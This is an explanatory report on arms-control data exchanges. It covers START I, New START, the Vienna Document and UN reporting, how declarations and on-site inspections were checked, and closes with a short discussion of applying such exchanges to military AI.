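# Military data exchanges between rivals: START, the Vienna Document and UN reporting, and what they imply for military AI

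## What is a military data exchange, and which ones matter here?

In a military data exchange, states agree to inform each other regularly, in a fixed format, about their armed forces. Each state's own statement of what it holds is called a declaration. The most detailed exchanges ran between Washington and Moscow under two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I (signed in 1991) and New START (signed in 2010). Each government gave the other a list of its long-range nuclear missiles, their launchers and its heavy bombers, and their locations. States in Europe, North America and Central Asia have exchanged figures on troops and conventional weapons since the early 1990s. The United Nations collects yearly reports on arms transfers and military spending from members willing to send them.

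Rivals exchange military data even though an enemy can use a list of missile bases as a list of targets. As START I ran out in 2009, the United States and Russia both wanted a cheaper and simpler system, but both saw value in keeping some of the openness. Senator Jon Kyl, who later voted against New START, warned that November that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" about Russian forces, and that Russia would lose its information about American ones. Shortly before the US Senate took up New START, Amy Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for Congress, predicted complaints that the treaty would tell the United States too little about Russian forces and that it would tell Russia too much about American ones.

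Part of the explanation is that revealing some weapons does much more harm than revealing others. The exposure cost is the military damage a state suffers because a declaration or inspection reveals something a rival can exploit. It is fairly low for a missile in a concrete silo, since satellites can find the silo anyway. It is higher for a missile on a truck, which survives by being hard to find. START I dealt with this by setting different rules for peacetime and crisis. Under the U.S. State Department's text of the *START Treaty*, road-mobile launchers normally had to stay in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. In an "operational dispersal" they could leave, and the state that moved them could suspend its notifications and refuse inspections until the dispersal ended. The rival learned how many launchers there were but gained no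 right to track them during a war.

### The five instruments

START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine carried out its obligations. The treaty expired in December 2009.

New START, between the United States and Russia alone, lowered the ceilings to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. It took effect in February 2011. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, which expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

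The Vienna Document covers conventional forces, including soldiers, tanks, artillery and aircraft. The states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted it in 1990 and have revised it several times, most recently in 2011. The OSCE now has 57 states, including the United States and Russia. The document is a confidence- and security-building measure, which commits states to be open about their forces and exercises but does not itself limit them.

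The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after the Gulf War. Each year the UN asks every member to report its imports and exports of small arms and of seven categories of major weapons, such as battle tanks. Participation peaked at 126 countries in 2001 and had fallen to 72 by 2012 (Global Issues, *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting*, 2014).

The General Assembly created the UN Report on Military Expenditures in 1980 and uses it to ask members each year what they spend on their armed forces. A government can complete the report without naming any bases or weapons.

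### How an exchange works

An exchange begins with baseline data. For START I, the two sides had to enter these data in a long memorandum before they signed the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the memorandum covered the number, type and location of missiles, launchers and bombers, the associated facilities and support equipment, and the technical characteristics of the missiles. The fixed categories mattered because the two sides could compare totals only if they meant the same thing by a "deployed" missile.

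A baseline goes out of date as soon as something moves, so the parties also send notifications, messages that each report a single change or event within a set time. START I had 153 numbered kinds, including reports that construction of a new silo had begun, that a missile had completed a journey between facilities, and that a bomber had stayed more than 24 hours at certain sites. The two governments sent these messages through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices they kept in continuous contact, and the receiving side had one hour to acknowledge each message. Every six months the parties updated the whole database.

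The other side then compares the declaration with what it can see. Its main tools are national technical means, the satellites, radars and other remote sensors that a state operates without the other's permission. Woolf points out that the United States and Russia draw most of their information from these sensors, and would run them with or without a treaty. A treaty adds a promise not to interfere with the sensors and not to hide weapons from them. START I also let one side ask the other to display mobile launchers or bombers in the open. Declarations make satellite images more useful because they give analysts a figure to check. If a government has declared eight launchers in a small area and a satellite photographs nine, the analyst has a definite discrepancy to raise.

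Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone, so the treaties used on-site inspection, a visit by the other state's inspectors to compare a declaration with what is there. START I allowed inspectors to examine randomly chosen deployed missiles at short notice to confirm that none carried more warheads than the database listed.

Inspectors can often detect cheating by checking a small sample. Suppose a state with a large force has secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors check ten missiles a year at random. The chance that none of those ten has extra warheads is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 65 percent chance of finding a violation in the first year, and about 96 percent over three years. This calculation assumes that the state cannot steer inspectors away from the altered missiles, which is why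 short notice matters so much. It also covers only declared missiles. Finding a missile hidden at an undeclared site would depend on satellites, other intelligence, or the separate visits that START I allowed at suspect sites.

Some discrepancies have innocent causes, and treaty language is sometimes unclear. Woolf describes the final judgement about compliance as more political than technical, because leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous finding matters. Each START treaty therefore set up a standing commission where one side could raise a question and the other could explain or correct the fault before anyone retaliated. The START I commission also settled details the negotiators had left open, including which parts of the data the public could see.

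### Who receives the data

In a military data exchange, a state can give information to its main rival and withhold it from everyone else, including its own citizens. Such information is neither fully secret nor open, though governments often discuss military secrecy as if those were the only options.

The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* sets out the commission's 1994 rules for START I, which sort all 153 kinds of notification by who may read them. A party could publish the contents of 100 of them, including the six-monthly update, starting three months after the activity in question. The same delay applied to another 29, including those on the dispersal of mobile missiles, but the state that had supplied the information could forbid publication. The governments kept the remaining 24 confidential. These included reports of weapons lost in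 accidents and data from the unique identifiers of mobile missiles, the serial numbers that let the other side track individual missiles. Neither side could publish geographic coordinates from any notification.

New START began with even more secrecy. In 2011 an American official said that "All exchanges are classified". Pavel Podvig (2011), in *Where is the New START data*, called this position disgraceful because Washington was withholding from the public what it had already sent to Moscow. His complaint was about accountability, the ability of citizens to judge what their governments do with nuclear weapons. It is a serious complaint, but the exchange could serve its military purpose without publication, because each government could still check the other's forces.

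Vienna Document declarations go to a wider but still closed group of 57 governments, which includes a state's allies, its rivals and its rivals' allies. The information is correspondingly less sensitive than warhead loadings, and states may keep inspectors out of some sensitive areas. Reports to the two UN instruments are public, so a government that files one has to assume that every possible enemy will read it.

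### Holdings, transfers and spending

The instruments also measure different things. The START treaties and the Vienna Document cover holdings, meaning the weapons, forces or facilities a state possesses. The UN Register mainly covers transfers of weapons across borders. UNODA, the UN office that runs the Register, also lets states report their holdings and their purchases from domestic factories as optional background. Chalmers and Greene write in *Developing the UN Register* that the Register began with transfers in the expectation that holdings and national production would follow.

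Neighbours can't work out how many tanks a country has from its reported arms imports or military spending. A country that builds its own tanks can double its tank force and still truthfully report no imports. Spending figures cover domestic production, but they combine it with wages, fuel and pensions, and the same sum buys very different forces in different countries.

One advantage of reporting transfers rather than holdings is that two governments know about each transfer. If one state reports selling forty tanks and the buyer reports receiving thirty, anyone can spot the gap without sending an inspector. UNODA calls this a "built-in verification mechanism" in *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), though it acknowledges that not all the reports match. The check fails when neither side reports, and it doesn't cover weapons that never leave the country that made them.

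### How firmly the promises bind

The START treaties were legally binding. A state could withdraw from New START by giving at least three months' notice and stating its reasons. Russia instead declared a suspension. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) called that step legally invalid and listed the notifications and data updates that Russia had failed to provide. The treaty's legal force gave Washington clear grounds for the accusation but did not get Russia to resume providing the data.

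The Vienna Document is politically binding. Governments have committed to it and others can hold them to their word, but it is not a treaty and needed no ratification. This makes it faster to update. According to the OSCE, amendments normally take effect on the day the participating states adopt them. The UN instruments are less binding still. The General Assembly requests reports, and a state that sends none breaks no treaty. The later Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, legally obliges its parties to report their arms imports and exports every year.

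The table sets the five instruments side by side.

| Instrument | Parties | What they declare | Who receives it | How often | How others check it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union, then Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Number, type and location of long-range missiles, launchers and bombers | The other parties; much of it public after three months | Every six months, with notifications in between | National technical means, inspections, monitors at missile plants, missile test data | Expired December 2009 |
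| New START | United States and Russia | As above, plus the warheads on each deployed missile | The other party; totals may be public | Every six months, with notifications in between | National technical means, up to 18 inspections a year | Expired 5 February 2026 |
| Vienna Document | 57 OSCE states | Troops, major conventional weapons, deployment plans, budgets, large exercises | The other participating governments | Yearly, in December; exercises in advance | Up to three inspections a year in each state, evaluation visits, observers at exercises | In force, but the exchange with Russia has broken down |
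| UN Register of Conventional Arms | All UN members, voluntarily | Arms imports and exports; holdings optional | The public | Yearly | Comparison of exporters' and importers' reports | Operating, with fewer reports than in 2001 |
| UN Report on Military Expenditures | All UN members, voluntarily | Military spending | The public | Yearly | No inspection | Operating |

Washington and Moscow thus have no agreed exchange of data on their nuclear holdings, and a replacement does not look close. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The outlook for conventional forces is little better. In December, Yulia Zhdanova, who heads Russia's delegation to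 the arms control talks in Vienna, questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in a future arms control mechanism, in an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026).

Even so, some researchers see these exchanges as a model for newer military technology. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states inside and outside the OSCE region should draw on the Vienna Document to make military uses of AI more transparent and predictable. A more ambitious exchange would cover a government's AI holdings, meaning the chips, data centres, trained models and deployed AI systems it controls, many of them inside classified programmes. Whether the older exchanges are a good model for this depends on what made declaration work in the cases where it did, and on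 whether military AI shares those features.

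## How did the Soviet Union come to declare its own missiles?

The Soviet Union first signed a full count of its long-range nuclear forces, a short list of totals, in June 1979. Twelve years later, in START I, it agreed to give the United States the location of every missile base, the technical characteristics of every missile type, and notice within days of any change in the figures.

### Secrecy in the SALT talks

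The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969. Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* reports that at an early session the chief American delegate, Gerard Smith, described his country's forces, including 1,054 land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 missiles on submarines. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, described the Soviet approach at a May 1994 meeting of veterans of the Carter and Brezhnev governments. In the transcript by Savranskaya and Welch (1994), *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, he recalls that Soviet negotiators waited for the Americans to offer a figure and then said yes or no. Sometimes they added or subtracted a little, but "all the numbers were American". Dobrynin claimed that his side never volunteered a figure on its nuclear arms. That is an exaggeration, given what Moscow signed in 1979, but it describes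 the usual practice.

The secrecy also divided the Soviet delegation. At one formal session its chairman, Vladimir Semenov, could not remember whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, corrected him and then asked an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware so specifically, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues". Allison (1974), in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, found it hardly conceivable that a Soviet officer would propose to an American that they keep Soviet civilians out of such discussions.

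Dobrynin's memories make the episode easier to believe. In a session the next morning, whose transcript the National Security Archive holds, he said that Soviet diplomats did not know the names of their own weapons and used the Western ones. His telegrams to Moscow called a new Soviet bomber the Backfire because he had no Russian name for it. He had seen it only in a photograph in an American magazine. When he asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to let the negotiators see the bombers at a factory or an airfield, the answer was no. Officers who gave him information asked him not to reveal that they had. The military drew up the negotiating positions, and the diplomats often had instructions to state positions without knowing the interests behind them.

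This made the talks harder for both sides. Dobrynin said he tried to put enough in his telegrams for the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, to decide whether the Americans were serious, but that it was sometimes very difficult to know.

The first agreement, SALT I, could work without the Soviet Union declaring its missiles. Paul Warnke, who negotiated SALT II for President Carter, told Walter Pincus in 1979 that SALT I had frozen ballistic missile launchers at the number already built or under construction. To check a freeze on silos, the United States mainly had to see whether the Soviet Union was digging new ones, and it could do that with satellites.

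### The SALT II data base

SALT II would have required cuts, so the two sides needed to agree on a starting figure. The treaty limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. In November 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that the agreement under negotiation would require the Soviet Union to dismantle about 300 of these systems, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

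The delegations signed two kinds of document in Vienna on 18 June 1979, both hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists. The first was a joint memorandum in which the parties agreed on what each had possessed on 1 November 1978. The second was a separate statement by each side of what it possessed on the day of signature. The Soviet statement was a full declaration because the Soviet Union made it on its own behalf.

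| | Soviet Union, November 1978 | Soviet Union, June 1979 | United States, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,398 | 1,398 | 1,054 |
| of which for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 576 | 608 | 550 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 950 | 950 | 656 |
| of which for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 128 | 144 | 496 |
| Heavy bombers | 156 | 156 | 573 |
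| Total launchers and bombers | 2,504 | 2,504 | 2,283 |

By its own signed figures, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 systems to reach the lower ceiling, and the United States 33. The Soviet total stayed the same between the two dates, less than eight months apart, but the number of its ICBM launchers for multiple-warhead missiles rose by 32.

Washington already had this information. The United States neither required the data for verification nor relied on them, according to the treaty history that the Federation of American Scientists hosts. The signature mattered because it showed that both sides were applying the treaty's terms in the same way. Under SALT II, once a side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried only one. Satellite photographs of silos could not show whether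 Moscow accepted that rule, but the figure of 608 did, because American analysts could work out the number the rule implied and compare the two. A signed figure also made later evasion harder. If Moscow had dismantled only 200 systems, it could not have argued that the Americans had miscounted at the start.

The Soviet total of 156 heavy bombers depended on how the term was defined. It left out the Backfire, whose status as a heavy bomber the two sides had disputed for years. They dealt with that aircraft separately, through a written Soviet statement and Brezhnev's assurance that production would not exceed 30 a year.

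The data base contained no locations or technical details. The parties planned to update it at each session of their standing commission. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, which never entered into force.

### Stockholm and the INF Treaty

The next advance came in September 1986, when the Soviet Union and 34 other states of Europe and North America adopted the Stockholm Document, the forerunner of the Vienna Document. They promised 42 days' notice of exercises involving 13,000 troops or more. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, which the other could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. Soviet governments had long dismissed inspection on their territory as a cover for spying. By accepting these terms, the Soviet Union gave up that objection in principle,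 although the document did not require any state to list its weapons.

The Soviet Union agreed to declare missiles in December 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The most important Soviet one was the SS-20, a mobile missile that crews could hide and quickly redeploy, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Counting silos from space did not help to track it. In a memorandum of data attached to the treaty, each side therefore listed its missiles and launchers by type and number, the sites where it kept them, and their dimensions and weights. The parties updated the lists every six months.

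Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. In May 1991 an American team at the Kapustin Yar test range co-signed the report on the destruction of the last of 654 SS-20s, as Harahan records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

The two governments published the INF memorandum, including the coordinates of the sites. They could accept the exposure because every missile on the list was due to be destroyed within three years, and the risk would soon fall to almost nothing.

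The INF data left out some missiles that the United States believed were included. In October 1989 Moscow declared that it had destroyed its SS-23s, missiles with a range of about 300 miles. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some of its own working SS-23s. When the Americans asked, they learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. In *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), a statement to Congress, the Republican congressman Henry Hyde used the discovery to warn about the limits of verification.

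The Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty, to countries that were not parties to it. The United States replied that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, because all SS-23s were supposed to be declared and destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) describes both positions. The wording gave Moscow some support, since the memorandum covered the parties' own missiles. But Moscow had let Washington believe that the list included every SS-23, and a government relying on a declaration needs to know about weapons a rival has lent or given to its allies. Inspectors were unlikely to discover the omission because they could visit only the sites on the list. The United States learned of the transfers when a Soviet-allied government changed course and disclosed them. Bulgaria still held SS-23s in 1997, as did Slovakia,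 which had inherited some of Czechoslovakia's missiles.

### What START I added

START I, signed in July 1991, applied the INF method to weapons that both sides intended to keep. Besides the baseline data and six-monthly updates, each side had to report most changes within five days, giving the number and type of weapons, the date and the place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* describes other reports that were due in advance. A party planning to build ICBMs at a new factory had to give the location 90 days ahead, so that the other side could prepare to station monitors at the gates. Each party also sent a non-binding annual forecast of how its deployed forces would change. A party that expected to exceed its forecast had to send a correction 30 days beforehand.

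The parties deliberately gave coarse coordinates, normally to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.9 kilometres, which is precise enough for an analyst to find a base in a satellite image. If two similar-looking sites fell within the same minute, the other side could ask for a description or a more exact position.

Some of the declared data became part of START I's limits. The treaty counted each missile of an existing type as carrying the number of warheads stated for that type in the memorandum. The heavy Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, so the limit of 154 heavy missiles was also a limit of 1,540 warheads on those missiles. A false warhead number for one type would have distorted the count for every missile of that type.

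The START I notifications also had a different purpose from the 1979 data. The parties designed them to help each other interpret satellite observations and prepare inspections. There were 16 kinds of inspection, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*. Under a side agreement, the parties exhibited weapons to each other before the first inspections of the baseline data.

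Less was published than under the INF Treaty, because the coordinates stayed confidential. Unlike the INF missiles, these weapons would still be in service when outsiders read about them.

### Why Moscow changed

Because of satellites, the Soviet Union had less secrecy to lose by declaring its missiles, and American demands largely determined what it had to disclose. Neither factor explains why the change came between 1986 and 1991. Gorbachev's decisions best explain the timing, while the evidence for economic pressure is mostly indirect.

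The satellite explanation works best for silos. As late as 1960, Soviet spokesmen were calling satellite intelligence-gathering unlawful. By 1965, some American arms control officials had concluded that the United States could verify limits on missile launchers without inspectors on the ground, according to a history that the National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy satellite agency, released in 2025. When Moscow signed the figure of 1,398 ICBM launchers in 1979, it revealed very little. The explanation works less well for the timing, since the United States had been counting silos by satellite for well over a decade when Moscow agreed to list its bases, and for mobile missiles, whose details Moscow disclosed in 1987 even though secrecy still offered them real protection.

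American pressure is easy to document. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan repeated his charge that there was "a pattern of Soviet noncompliance" with earlier agreements, which would have made it hard for him to ask the Senate to accept a treaty on trust. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet START delegation from 1989, confirms that Washington pressed for tough controls on the movement of Soviet mobile missiles once it had dropped the idea of deploying its own. *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the START talks, argues that the treaty reflected Washington's idea of nuclear stability rather than Moscow's. That argument concerns which weapons the treaty cut, so it only indirectly supports the explanation that American pressure led the Soviet Union to declare its missiles.

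The United States did not always want the stricter rule, though. It pushed hardest for openness where the Soviet Union had the most to reveal. The United States had the advantage in sea-launched cruise missiles, and the Soviet side wanted a legally binding limit on them. Nazarkin's memoir chapter, *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, says the two sides settled for telling each other every year how many they were deploying, with a ceiling of 880 set outside the treaty.

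Economic weakness gave Moscow a reason to want arms agreements, and Nazarkin writes that the Soviet side saw a race in missile defences as ruinous. But this does not show that Moscow disclosed its missile data to save money. Nazarkin mentions low living standards mainly to explain why opposition to Gorbachev was growing at home.

The timing of the change and the opposition to it support the view that Gorbachev was responsible. He took power in March 1985. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the two sides agreed that verification of a future treaty should be effective, and the Soviet experts worked under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, as the University of Maryland's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986) records. The officers who held the secrets were now negotiating over them directly. According to Nazarkin, Gorbachev's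 concessions in the INF Treaty caused great indignation in the military establishment, and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for defence, tried repeatedly to stop the START talks. In March 1990 a meeting on the negotiating instructions turned into an argument over whether the Soviet Union needed the treaty at all. Gorbachev overruled Baklanov, who joined the attempted coup against him the following year.

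Nazarkin took part in these quarrels on the Foreign Ministry's side, and his account favours the ministry. Gorbachev was not the first Soviet leader to override his generals. An American SALT II negotiator told the broadcaster WGBH that Brezhnev had done so in 1974 to accept equal ceilings. But Brezhnev's concession concerned only how many weapons each side could have, whereas Gorbachev opened Soviet bases to inspection.

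The Soviet military still kept secrets from its diplomats after the change. In October 1990 it had Nazarkin insist on a right to build new silos to replace the SS-18 silos that the treaty would eliminate, but did not tell him why. When his American counterpart, Richard Burt, asked for the reason, Nazarkin guessed informally that it had to do with accidents and internal politics. Burt asked if he meant Kazakhstan, where 104 of the missiles stood, and Nazarkin nodded. Days later the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked the Soviet defence minister the same question, and the minister replied that there was no such plan. Cheney went home and alleged that the Russians had deceived the secretary of state. Two Soviet ministers had to send a formal letter to settle the matter.

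## What did Washington and Moscow declare under New START, and how was it checked?

Under New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague in April 2010, each side told the other how many long-range missiles, launchers and bombers it had, where they were based, and how many warheads its missiles were carrying. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government gave to the Senate, explains the rules clause by clause. It gives the American reading, and Moscow may have understood some passages differently.

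### Three limits

The two sides had seven years, until February 2018, to meet three limits. Each could have at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A missile counted as deployed when it was in its silo, on its truck or in its submarine. The negotiators added the limit of 800 so that neither side could keep many empty silos and submarine tubes and fill them quickly.

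Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* gives both sides' totals for the day the treaty took effect, and the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* gives Russia's for March 2022. The later American figures are from September 2022.

| | Limit | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 | United States, September 2022 | Russia, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
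| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 659 | 526 |
| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,420 | 1,474 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 761 |

Russia was already within two of New START's three limits on the day the treaty took effect. Critics argued in 2010 that Russia would have reduced its forces even without a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). If they were right, the United States gained more from the limit on future growth and the data Russia shared than from the cuts.

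New START counted the reentry vehicles actually mounted on each missile, whereas START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile type. A reentry vehicle is the hard shell, usually a cone, that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Under the new rule, a government could lower its total by taking warheads off its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that all 400 deployed American ICBMs carry a single warhead, though about half of them could carry three. Counting three warheads for each missile in that half would have doubled the total for American ICBMs to about 800.

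The disadvantage was that analysts could no longer calculate a rival's warhead total by counting its missiles and multiplying, so they needed the rival's own figure and a way to check it.

The treaty still used a fixed count for bombers, one warhead each, although the United States alone has an estimated 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers. Neither side keeps nuclear weapons loaded on bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have been zero. The negotiators settled on one as a compromise, and American officials defended it by arguing that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike. The limit of 1,550 therefore did not cover all the nuclear weapons each side could deliver, and it also excluded warheads in storage.

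### What the database contained

Each side sent the other its full data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect. The database began with the totals that the treaty limited, then listed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and bombers base by base, with the number of missiles, launchers and warheads at each. Other parts covered storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and space launch sites. Neither side was obliged to accept the figures it received.

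Inspectors measured a missile and compared it with the declared technical data, such as the length and diameter of each missile type, to confirm that it was the type the host said it was. The declared dimensions also determined which spaces inspectors could check, because they could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold a declared item. Site diagrams, which the two sides exchanged within 45 days of signing, set the boundaries of the area inspectors could enter.

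Some entries were compromises between accuracy and secrecy. The database listed a submarine in overhaul at its home base rather than at the shipyard. Listing the shipyard would have given inspectors a claim to visit it, and neither navy thought it could hide sensitive equipment there. Both sides accepted the inaccuracy because satellites can generally track submarines in port. Bombers had two entries, one for their home base and one for their current location.

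New START dropped START I's restricted areas for mobile missile launchers. It required each launcher to have a home base but let it go anywhere. The United States argued that a missile that is hard to find will survive a first strike, so its owner has less reason to fire early in a crisis. This was a large concession, because Washington had pressed for tight controls on these launchers in the 1980s.

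### One missile from factory to destruction

Suppose Russia builds a solid-fuelled ICBM for a truck-mounted launcher. At least 48 hours before the missile leaves the factory, Russia notifies the United States through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These messages use short numbered forms, whose templates the U.S. Department of Defense has put online. Form 9 covers departures from a factory and has fields for the missile's type, its unique identifier, the factory's name and coordinates, and the date. A message headed RNC/SOA 14-0212/9 would be the 212th that Russia sent in 2014, and the final 9 is the form number. The advance notice gives American analysts time to arrange to watch the missile leave by satellite.

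The missile comes under the treaty when it leaves the factory, but it does not yet count towards any of the three limits, because New START sets no limit on spare missiles. Russia has 30 days to move it to the base and must report its arrival within five days on form 3, which records the identifier, the place, the date and the new total at that place.

When a crew loads the missile onto its launcher, both become deployed, and Russia again has five days to report it. The missile now counts toward the limit of 700, while the launcher already counted toward the limit of 800 when it was empty. The warheads count toward the limit of 1,550, but Russia does not report them in this notification, because warhead numbers were the only kind of data that the two sides exchanged solely in the six-monthly update.

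Each side based that update on its forces as of 1 March and 1 September, and had 30 days to send it. The update replaced the whole database. It gave the national total of warheads, separate totals for land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each base. It did not give the number on each missile, which inspectors learned only when they reached a base.

If a missile comes off its launcher for maintenance, neither counts as deployed, and the missile's warheads drop out of the count. Russia's declared total could therefore fall without anyone dismantling a warhead. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* notes that American analysts could lower their estimate of Russia's deployed warheads between updates when Russia reported that a submarine entering long maintenance had unloaded its missiles.

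A missile left the database when its owner destroyed it or used it up. A test launch counted as elimination, and so did firing the first stage on a test stand. In 2024 the United States removed six Minuteman III ICBMs, three by launching them, two by firing their first stages on test stands and one by following the treaty's elimination procedure. A government that chose the elimination procedure sent the other side separate messages when it planned, began and finished the work, and the other side could inspect the result. To eliminate a bomber, the owner could cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, but not at a joint where the parts had been assembled. It then had to leave the pieces in view of satellites for 60 days.

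The unique identifier connects all these messages. The owner chooses and applies the number, so the number is not proof by itself, but the owner then has to account for the same missile at every stage. If inspectors find a missile whose number is not in the database, or belongs to a missile that should be somewhere else, the host has to explain it. A government could put the same number on two missiles, but it would risk inspectors seeing both, because a team could go straight from one base to another without leaving the country.

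### A visit to a missile base

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and bombers. These were the only inspections in which inspectors could check a warhead figure by sight. The other eight were Type Two inspections, which covered storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and formerly declared sites.

The inspecting side first told the host when its team of up to ten people would arrive and at which of two agreed airports. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Within another hour, the host had to stop anyone there from taking away a missile or a container large enough to hold one, opening a silo door or a submarine hatch, or starting to mount or remove reentry vehicles. The host had 24 hours to bring the team to the base.

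Some missiles might be away on submarines at sea or on trucks in the field, so the host had to tell the inspection team how many were present. If fewer than half of an ICBM base's missiles, or fewer than 30 percent of a submarine base's, were there, the team leader could choose another base or go home without using up one of the year's inspections.

At the base, the host briefed the inspectors for up to an hour and gave them a written list showing the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile there. The team leader then chose one missile to inspect, so the host had to commit to a figure for every missile before knowing which one the team would check. The leader could also pick one launcher that the host had listed as empty. If it held a missile, the team could count that missile's reentry vehicles too.

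The remaining steps prevented the host from removing a warhead between the inspectors' choice of missile and the warhead count. At a silo, inspectors confirmed the location with a satellite receiver. They stood within 50 metres, watched the door open and kept the rim in sight until the front section of the missile came out. They could look into every vehicle and container that came near. If the host took the front section to a building, the inspectors first checked that the building was empty, then followed the vehicle there and watched or sealed the doors.

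The host could remove the nose cone and cover the reentry vehicles out of the inspectors' sight. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered objects from no more than five metres away, count them and compare the count with the number the host had declared. Afterwards the team searched the room and the space under the nose cone for any reentry vehicle the host might have taken off.

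### What the inspectors did not see

The covers let the host prove the number of warheads without revealing their design. Inspectors could measure a rigid cover before the host put it on, presumably to make sure it could not hide two warheads, but they did not see the reentry vehicle underneath or learn whether it contained a nuclear weapon. They did not need to know, because the treaty counted every reentry vehicle as a warhead, even one with a conventional explosive. The two governments therefore did not have to solve the much harder problem of confirming that an object is a nuclear weapon without learning how it works.

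Missiles can also carry decoys and ballast, which did not count. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the host had to satisfy the inspectors, and could use a neutron detector to do so. The inspectors compared the reading with a figure they had calculated from the background radiation. They used the detector only to show that an object was not a weapon, so nobody had to take readings from a real warhead.

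Other restrictions kept inspectors from learning things by accident. They could speak to base staff only through their escorts, and the host examined their equipment on arrival and took any photographs they requested. In exceptional cases, such as a natural disaster or a military operation unrelated to the other side, a government could temporarily exempt a base from inspection.

### The chance of finding a false declaration

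Inspectors could check ten missiles a year, a small sample of several hundred. If a share *p* of the missiles carry more warheads than their owner declares, and inspectors check *n* missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to an imaginary force of 400 missiles. Ten checks represent one year of Type One inspections, and thirty represent three years.

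| Missiles with undeclared warheads | One check | Ten checks | Thirty checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (50%) | 50% | 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 40 (10%) | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20 (5%) | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 4 (1%) | 1% | 10% | 26% |

The inspections were therefore good at exposing large-scale cheating but poor at exposing cheating on a few missiles. How much this matters depends on what a small violation would achieve. If Russia had secretly put two extra warheads on each of 40 missiles in March 2022, when it declared 1,474 warheads, its true total would have been 1,554, four above the limit. Doing the same on 20 missiles would have made the declaration false but left the total within the limit. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs. At two per missile, Russia would have had to alter 200 missiles, and American inspectors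 would have had an 87.5 percent chance of finding at least one in their first three checks.

The State Department argues that the possibility of detection discourages false declarations. Even a 40 percent chance of exposure within a year is a high risk for a government to take to add 40 warheads to some 1,500.

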